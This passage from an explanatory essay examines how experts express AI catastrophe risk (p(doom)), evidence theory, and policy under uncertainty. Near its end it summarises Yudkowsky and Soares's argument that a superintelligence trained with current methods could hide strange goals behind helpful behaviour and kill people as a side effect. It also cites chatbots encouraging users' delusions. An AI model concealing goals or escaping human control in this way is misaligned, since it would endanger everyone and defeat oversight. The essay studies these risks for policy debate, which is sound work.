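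Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on particular tests or its effects on the economy. Such events are common enough to show who predicts them well. The difficulty is choosing a milestone that matters. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Both researchers agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

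Harford gives an older example of an accurate forecast that wouldn't have helped. A major mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but its planners did not seriously consider whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

### How a guess gains authority

Narayanan and Kapoor subtitle their essay "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". In their account, an expert first expresses a vague fear as a percentage. People associate percentages with measurement, so they take the figure more seriously than they would have taken the fear. Policymakers then turn the figure back into a vague feeling, which may be quite different from the expert's.

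Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission when she appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* in 2023. Khan considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their figure were about a thousand times lower, around 0.015%.

Khan had treated 15% as good news, but in September 2026 much of the public treated Hubinger's similar figure of "more than 10%" as an emergency. Axios compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators.

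Shendruk argues that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the audience has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to examine. Gold accepts that technical people can usefully exchange probabilities to compare their beliefs, but he thinks outsiders assume the numbers are based on data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, but Gold says nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI.

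These are good reasons to explain where a number comes from, but they don't show that officials would be better off with words. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with its content. But the readers of intelligence reports in the previous section also badly misunderstood phrases. And experts noticed Khan's unusual idea of optimism only because she gave a number. If she had called herself an optimist without giving one, they would probably have assumed she used the word as they did.

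### Reasons that citizens could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, an official who acts on a forecast must be able to justify it to the public, so the forecaster must be able to justify it to the official. Someone who predicts the odds for the Kentucky Derby owes no such explanation, because people can ignore the prediction.

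Explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. Restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify, would be such a policy, because the people and companies that benefit from them would suffer a definite loss to avert a speculative one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say this concern contributed to the opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but many of the scholars who objected thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

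This principle rules out a law justified only by an expert's estimate that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. It is a weaker objection to a law whose supporters explain how the harm would happen and how the law would prevent it, and use the number only to summarize how seriously they take the danger.

The principle also leaves out the people a risky technology endangers. A government that declines to restrict AI exposes them to whatever risk the developers create, and they could reasonably reject that too. As Axios notes, almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that planes have crashed and drugs have poisoned people, so caution about those products doesn't depend on a controversial belief. The two sides disagree about whether caution about AI does.

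### Small probabilities and vast losses

An official who accepts a probability would usually multiply it by the size of the loss, as with the $1 billion safety measure, and choose the policy with the best balance of costs and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about applying this method to extinction. Some people count all the future lives, physical or simulated, that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that even a minute probability outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because disbelief might lead to an eternity in hell. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction is still equivalent to 80 million deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

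Gowers gives a harmless example of such a multiplication when he explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants colleagues to work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Nobody knows whether 0.1% is realistic, but even if the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the expected saving would be about 8,000 lives and the work would still look worthwhile. The argument therefore depends very little on the 0.1% estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor needn't object to Tsimerman's choice, since their argument concerns public policy, but the same kind of multiplication could support almost any restriction.

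The comparison with Pascal suits a one-in-a-billion risk better than it suits the probabilities people usually give for AI. People routinely insure against risks of 10%, or even 0.38%. One commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody would want a critical component of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

A better way to keep an enormous loss from dominating the calculation is to include the policy's effect on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that it is uncertain even whether restricting AI would make things better or worse. If a ban were equally likely to raise or lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, its expected effect on that risk would be zero, and the size of the loss would make no difference.

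### Policies for an unknown level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay centers on resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. The table summarizes the measures they propose.

| Aim | Examples | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protecting the free press and equitable labor markets | Helps whatever happens with AI |
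| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government | Helps whatever happens with AI |
| Prepare for harm from AI | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections | Helps whatever happens with AI |
| Spread AI and control over it | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Helps if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control |

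The table includes research because the two think it could settle part of the question. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further study could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation probably won't settle the chance of a nuclear war, because that depends on future events. AI seems to resemble both cases. Researchers may discover whether a training method produces controllable systems, but they can't observe today which systems companies will build in 2035.

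People with very different expectations support some of these measures. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans. They agreed that governments should require AI companies to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check the systems, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

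Restrictions on what companies can release are more divisive. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration. An executive order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would meet all three conditions.

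They expect such restrictions to gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only that far behind the best closed ones. They would rather strengthen defenses. They recall that when worms began to spread across the internet, companies patched their software faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Against biological weapons, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which helps whether or not an attacker has used AI. They concede that governments have so far done little of this, and that the US federal government is not known for doing it well.

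The case for resilience is strongest for harms that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack or a local epidemic. Nobody can recover from extinction, so only measures that prevent the event Hubinger described, or stop it from spreading to everyone, would help. Screening orders for dangerous biological materials might do that, but it is less clear what would work against a superintelligence that had already escaped human control.

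The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing those measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This advice is sensible only if a superintelligence that the measures would make harder to control is fairly unlikely, or far enough away to leave time to change course. So they too rely on a rough, unstated probability.

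### Who bears the burden of proof

The 2024 essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter asked how its authors could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. The commenter agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also check that the policies help if the risk is high.

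This second condition makes the recommendation much more demanding. Audits and incident reports do some good at any level of risk, but they may fall far short if the risk is high. A halt to AI development might be justified if the risk is high but would be very wasteful if it is negligible. If no available policy is adequate in both cases, governments have to decide which mistake to risk, and that depends partly on how likely they think each case is.

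Alexander makes a related point in his reply to Cowen, where he criticizes people who reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because there was no base rate for such visits. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that mistake outright, since they want governments to prepare. But the unreliability of forecasts doesn't by itself show whether restrictions are needed.

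A footnote in the essay gives a partial answer, which is that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. People who want to restrict freedom because the risk is high must defend their estimates, including against the suspicion that they are inflated. Anyone who called for restrictions because the risk was low would have to do the same. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a new law. But failing to meet the burden shows only that nobody has yet justified the restriction, which is a weaker conclusion than the essay's.

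Narayanan and Kapoor need separate arguments to show that restrictions would do harm, and they give some in their later work. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, expose everyone to flaws in the same few models, and leave society unprepared if someone stole one. These arguments don't require a p(doom), but they do assume, as the two say openly, that AI will follow the patterns of past technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They are therefore using past technologies as a reference class, although a looser one than a numerical forecast would need. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to follow those patterns.

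The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, challenges the same assumption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to invalidate Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world testing and adoption to slow this down, but acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

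Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and warns in his title that the answers may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge at the start of their essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to use. If it does, a rule that requires demonstrated harm before any restriction would fail when restriction mattered most.

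The burden should therefore depend on how easily people could undo a mistake. Nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company can release a delayed model later. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments would give up new powers so readily, but their historical examples are mixed. The US government eventually lifted its restrictions on encryption software after court rulings and executive action, but the surveillance that grew in response to dynamite terrorism helped create a lasting expansion of state power.

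## Reporting ranges, evidence and ignorance instead of one number

Scott Alexander would give 50% both for a fair coin and for a process he knew nothing about, and he thinks anyone who cares about the difference can ask. Some writers want forecasters to report the difference from the start. They accept numbers but think one number is too few when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, develops such a proposal for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He separates randomness, such as which face of a die will land upward, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He thinks that probability handles randomness very well, but that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. Similarly, disaster researchers tend to assume that some uncertainty is too extreme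 to quantify in practice, according to Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to their field for forecasters.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. He then asks three questions that sound alike:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star among six faces, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. This is the *belief* in a star.
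- How far does the evidence leave a star open? You can exclude only the two blank faces, so the answer is 4/6, or 67%. This is the *plausibility* of a star.
- How likely is a star? If the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the answer is 1/3, or 33%.

Belief and plausibility come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that does not contradict it. The gap between them is ignorance. If the gap is zero, both equal the claim's probability.

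Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. For rolling a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Alexander's fair coin would be [0.5, 0.5, 0] and his unidentified process [0, 0, 1], so the triplets distinguish two cases that would both be given a probability of 50%.

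The theory also allows for unreliable sources. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the belief in his guilt is 80%. The other 20% is ignorance, not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man. Similarly, an analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable can change the expert's triplet from [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], moving 0.7 to ignorance.

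Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version of the theory can also express the fear that something nobody has yet imagined may happen, whereas a probability covers only the possibilities a person has in mind. This matters less for a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will kill everyone, since one of the two answers must be right, but more when forecasters answer it by adding up a list of ways it could happen.

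### Combining two experts

In Lohn's main worked example, one expert is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% confident. The result depends on what they mean by the other 85% and 80%.

Suppose the experts mean the remainder as ignorance, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The question stays open only if neither expert's evidence settles it, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Its plausibility is 1 because neither expert has offered evidence against it.

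Now suppose each expert means that the remainder is certainty of safety, which gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the entries gives three results:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up the rest to add up to 1, which makes the belief 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule, a common alternative, counts the contradictions as ignorance. The table also includes a case where an analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable.

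| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So two experts who said 15% and 20% can produce a combined belief well above both figures or well below both. Lohn takes this as a reason to ask experts what they mean, which is fair. But the 0.042 also assumes a starting probability of 50%, because Dempster's rule with no ignorance gives the same answer as starting at 50% and applying Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability. Any estimate below 50% therefore counts as new evidence for safety.

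That is a strange way to read a p(doom). Suppose both experts started from 1%, and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. One expert's evidence multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 17 and the other's by about 25. Someone who started from 1% and had both sets of evidence would arrive at about 81%. The same two estimates can therefore combine to give 4% or 81%, depending on where the experts began.

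Dempster's rule gives more extreme results as experts are added. Suppose ten experts each assign 10% to catastrophe. If they leave the other 90% as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If they assign the other 90% to safety, it is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Neither result is a sensible summary of ten experts who agree on 10%.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who forecast AI catastrophes have mostly read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which behaves much like an average, so pooling ten identical triplets would return the same triplet. For his two 30% reliable experts, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their individual views. This method is better for most collections of p(doom) figures, and its results are far less dramatic.

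Dempster's rule can go wrong even with independent experts, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about medical diagnosis. In a version about AI, one expert is 99% certain that it will do moderate harm, another is 99% certain that it will do none, and each puts the remaining 1% on extinction. Extinction is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule discards the contradictions and gives extinction a belief of 100%. Yager's rule would leave 99.99% as ignorance.

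### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance and compares only the evidence on each side. This formula gives the 1/3 for the die. A different method would split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety. The two methods can give very different probabilities for the same triplet, as these three triplets show. Lohn considers all three as possible interpretations of an expert's estimate of 25%.

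| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

The middle row describes someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn's formula gives 25% because there is three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. Moving 0.001 from the evidence against to the evidence for would double the answer to 50%. In the last row, there is modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the formula gives 100%. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as in effect a 50% prior, which fits the even split better than the formula.

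The choice of how to treat ignorance also affects how large a disagreement appears. In a study Lohn cites, skeptics about AI risk put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the case for safety and how much they didn't know. Their triplets for catastrophe, safety and ignorance could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety turns these into probabilities of 25% and 50%, so the 250-fold gap becomes twofold. Nobody asked the two groups about their ignorance, and Lohn presents the triplets only as a mathematical possibility.

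He also expects ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. But a claim can have high plausibility only because nobody has looked for evidence against it. A newspaper that reported a 99.7% plausibility of human extinction would probably mislead more people than one that reported Hubinger's 10%.

### What belief measures

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The quote comes from the abstract of *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), where Pearl adds that the methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness.

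Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the available evidence *proves* a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. He illustrates the difference with a bet. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails, so Paul's chance of winning is 50% with either sandwich. Yet Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win when the filling is unknown. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief rises to 50%, because heads would then guarantee a win. Learning that it is turkey has the same effect. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer can't change the chance of winning.

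Belief is the right quantity for some questions. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a 1999 message to a mailing list, Pearl describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and will get out of it if the school has any alternative. The teacher wants to know the chance that the timetable will *force* him to work that day. An official worried about AI usually needs to know how likely the catastrophe is instead, and evidence that falls well short of proof may be enough to act on.

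Lohn acknowledges that different rules give strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also says officials should be as skeptical of experts' views on the strength of the evidence as of their probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication. Belief and plausibility might turn out less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if judging an expert's reliability is easier than judging the claim.

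Most of these problems don't affect his practical recommendation. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. Answering these questions doesn't require Dempster's rule. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" would have been more informative to the public if he had also said whether he was weighing strong evidence on both sides or very little on either.

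### Sets of probabilities

A forecaster can also admit ignorance within ordinary probability theory by keeping every probability that fits what is known. The three hidden faces of Lohn's die might have zero to three stars, so the probability of rolling a star could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The lowest and highest values match the belief and plausibility here, but Lohn warns that they don't always match when sources conflict.

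Pearl uses an old puzzle to show how far the result of Dempster's rule can differ from the range of probabilities the information allows. A court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each is equally likely to be the guilty one. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows which he prefers to name. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could be anything from 0, if the jailer never names prisoner 2 when he has a choice, to 1/2, if he always does. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which is more precise than the information can support. Pearl adds that reporting the full range has the opposite fault, because in practice the range is often too broad to be informative.

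A broad range can be enough to settle a decision. Half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. The hypothetical safety measure discussed earlier is worth buying at every probability in that range if it costs $1 billion, and at none of them if it costs $100 billion. An official would be left undecided only at a price in between, such as $10 billion, where the measure breaks even at a probability of 2%.

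### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Reporting a range can also confuse the person who has to decide. In spring 2011, advisers gave President Obama probabilities ranging from 30 or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that Obama needed one probability and a separate statement of confidence. Jeffrey Friedman also led the study of rounded forecasts described earlier, and Richard Zeckhauser is an economist at Harvard. They compare the decision to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80% are. The chance of drawing red is the average, 60%, and anyone who acts on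 a lower figure is giving extra weight to the 40% urn. They conclude that a range of probabilities always implies a single probability. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% had seemed equally credible to Obama, he should have acted on their average, 69%.

"Confidence" needs a clearer meaning too. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), the same two researchers note that analysts and officials often struggle to define it. Their 2014 proposal is to report how far new information might move the estimate within a stated time. They illustrate it with hypothetical reports that all put the chance that bin Laden is there at 70%:

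- Analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%.
- Within a month there is a 35% chance that they confirm he is there, a 15% chance that they rule it out, and a 50% chance that they learn nothing.

Waiting is much more valuable in the latter case. The possible future estimates must average out to the present one, here 0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.5 × 70% = 70%, so the method also exposes inconsistent forecasters. A person with a p(doom) of 10% might say that next year's experiments have a 20% chance of raising it to 30% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%. A government could use that forecast to judge what it could gain by waiting. It couldn't do this with Lohn's ignorance figure, because an expert can be very ignorant about superintelligence and still expect to learn nothing useful in time.

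### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 and 2001, climate scientists argued about whether to give probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had commissioned 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They ranged from a rich world that burned fossil fuels heavily to a cleaner and more equal one, and none assumed new climate policies. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) gave no best guess or probabilities and called all the scenario groups "equally sound".

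Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in May 2001. The summary of his article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, says that to combat warming "we must first assess just how likely it is to occur." Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They called for research on all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about which was most likely.

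Schneider set out his reasons more fully in *Climate Change* (2006). The scenarios and climate models together allowed about 1.5 to 6°C of warming by 2100, a range he considered to run from significant to "utterly catastrophic" change. He argued that politicians who must also pay for housing, security and clean water need to know which is more likely, and that if scientists won't say, politicians will guess what the scientists think. People don't put all their effort into deflecting ten-kilometer asteroids, he wrote, because they know the odds of an impact are about one in 100 million per year. When he asked his audiences whether the equal, clean world was more probable than the fossil-fuel one, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands said yes. This was an informal poll of people who had come to hear him, but it is hard to believe that the two scenarios were equally likely.

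Schneider's opponents reasonably replied that emissions depend on what people decide to do, which no measurement can reveal in advance. The IPCC's 2001 assessment called subjective probabilities unavoidable for many climate outcomes but left the emissions scenarios without any. Schneider himself admitted that a single scenario strictly has zero probability, because it is one exact path among countless possible ones.

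Part of his warning soon came true. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted a probability distribution for future warming, but the scenario developers had declined to weight the scenarios. In 2001, Wigley and Raper therefore treated every scenario as equally likely, a weighting that nobody had defended. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the IPCC called this the most controversial assumption in their work. Elsewhere in the report, it set out both positions and noted that any weighting of future emissions requires subjective judgment.

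Some climate scientists now estimate how likely different emissions scenarios are. Huard and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, compared the standard scenarios with emissions simulated by four models of the economy and energy use. They concluded that the highest-emission scenario, SSP5-8.5, is unlikely in the second half of the century. That is useful to anyone deciding whether to build a sea wall for that scenario, even though the estimate depends on the models. A p(doom) combines the partly technical question of whether a training method produces controllable systems with the question of whether companies will choose to use it, which is a matter of human choice, as emissions are.

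### Plans that hold up across many futures

Nakicenovic and Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, later proposed a way to make decisions without agreed probabilities. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) describe the usual procedure as "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and officials then choose the policy with the best expected result. They think this fails under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. Officials also tend to believe whichever expert's probabilities suit their priorities.

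The alternative, called robust decision making, starts from the policies:

1. A computer generates a large number of plausible futures and works out how each policy would do in them.
2. Analysts look for a policy that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.
3. They identify the futures in which that policy does badly, and look for cheap ways to hedge against them.
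4. They calculate how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

Probabilities therefore appear at the end of the analysis, as thresholds. A small example uses invented losses for three policies in two futures. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for that future.

| Policy | Loss if AI is easy to control | Loss if AI is hard to control | Largest regret | Best on average if the chance of "hard" is |
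|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0 | 100 | 80 | below 6.7% |
| Staged controls | 5 | 30 | 10 | 6.7% to 67% |
| Immediate halt | 25 | 20 | 25 | above 67% |

Staged controls have the smallest worst-case regret. They are also the best choice on average whether someone puts the chance that AI is hard to control at 10% or 60%, so two people with those estimates can agree on a policy without settling their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same idea in their policies for an unknown level of risk, but without the calculation.

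### Whether a single weighting returns

Friedman and Zeckhauser would say that an official who picks staged controls is still acting on a probability. But as with the safety measure, the choice implies only that the probability lies within a range, here 6.7% to 67% if the official wants to minimize average losses.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to take the midpoint of a range also requires a choice of scale. The ordinary midpoint of 0.25% and 12% is about 6%. But someone who thinks in multiples, as people often do with rare events, would choose about 1.7%, which is roughly seven times 0.25% and one-seventh of 12%. The $10 billion safety measure breaks even at 2%, so it is worth buying at 6% but not at 1.7%. An official deciding whether to buy it needs a judgment about which parts of the range are more credible, and they are right that someone has to make that judgment.

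Robust methods can also bring a weighting back without anyone noticing. Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts make subjective choices about which models, futures and policies to include, and they say their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. The result also depends on the size of the losses. If every loss in the "hard to control" column were ten times larger, the largest regret would be 100 for staged controls and 25 for a halt, so an official who wanted to minimize the largest regret would now choose the halt. But a halt would have the lowest average loss only if the chance of "hard" were above about 17%. Between 0.7% and 17%, staged controls would have the lowest. The official would therefore be acting as if p(doom) were fairly high, without having stated or defended that probability.

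The method works best when a good compromise exists. Lempert and colleagues concede that predict-then-act is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against different dangers at once, and AI may be such a case. If staged controls were barely better than none at containing a superintelligence, their loss in the original table might be 95 instead of 30. They would then not be the best policy on average at any probability. The official would have to choose between no restrictions and a halt, depending on whether the chance that AI is hard to control is above or below 24%.

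## Near-certain forecasts of disaster or of safety

Some people put the chance of disaster close to 0% or close to 100%. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on Doom Debates, an online show about AI risk, Tegmark put p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, above 90%, and Ball put it below 0.1%. Both forecasts are confident, and each leaves little chance that the other side is right.

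### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, originally to build superintelligence himself. The title is a conditional forecast. Soares stated the condition more fully in a podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), where he said that building superintelligence any time soon with "anything remotely like modern methods" would be a death sentence.

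1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They understand the process that fits a system to its training data, but not what comes out, so they can't find and delete the line of code behind a bad behavior.
2. Training rewards behavior, and many different motives can produce the same behavior. A system that acts helpfully in training may be pursuing something that only happens to coincide with helpfulness there.
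3. Small differences become large ones as the system gains abilities. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food that kept their ancestors healthy, and once people had the technology, they invented Oreos.
4. A superintelligence with odd goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect.

The book adds that engineers would get only one real attempt, because a failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

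Soares isn't reassured by the fact that today's chatbots are mostly helpful. An AI that cares about people would look helpful in training, but so would one with strange goals that overlap with helpfulness, so he counts the good behavior as no evidence either way. He looks instead at cases where the two kinds of AI would behave differently, such as when chatbots encourage a user's delusions even though they answer correctly when asked how to help such a person. This test is reasonable, but if bad behavior in unusual situations supports his theory that chatbots have strange goals, good behavior in those situations must weaken it.

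Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they can be so sure about something so unfamiliar by comparing their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt. Nobody can calculate the exact path it will take, but almost all the paths lead to the same outcome. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review that quotes the passage, objects that the comparison suggests the confidence of a natural law. The form of the argument is sound, since people can know an outcome without knowing the details. But people know that ice melts from long experience and a good theory of heat, whereas it is disputed whether almost all paths from superintelligence lead to extinction.

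### Why Yudkowsky won't quote a p(doom)

Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom), although many people assume he invented it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reproduces his reasons:

- A useful probability would depend on what people do.
- People with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen.
- Forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort the intuition.
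- Most people have never practiced calibration, so they can't express such a number meaningfully.
- In practice people use the number as a kind of astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters on the post found this question just as vague. One asked whose policy he meant, and whether several inadequate policies could count if they were adequate together. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero, which would again require a probability. A third thought it would be "crazy" to discuss an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's.

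That last objection is a good one, because a writer who says that everyone dies has already told readers that the probability is near 100%, and they will fill in the figure. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander calls MIRI "kind of cagey" about its probability and estimates it at around 95–99%, while putting his own below 25%.

Yudkowsky's demand that forecasts state their condition is more useful. MIRI's forecast assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, which MIRI's members hope a global ban will prevent. A person who gives extinction a 95% chance if superintelligence arrives, and a successful ban a 50% chance, has an overall p(doom) from superintelligence of at most about 48%. That person would seem half as worried as someone who agreed on the 95% but thought a ban hopeless.

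### Reviews that dispute the certainty

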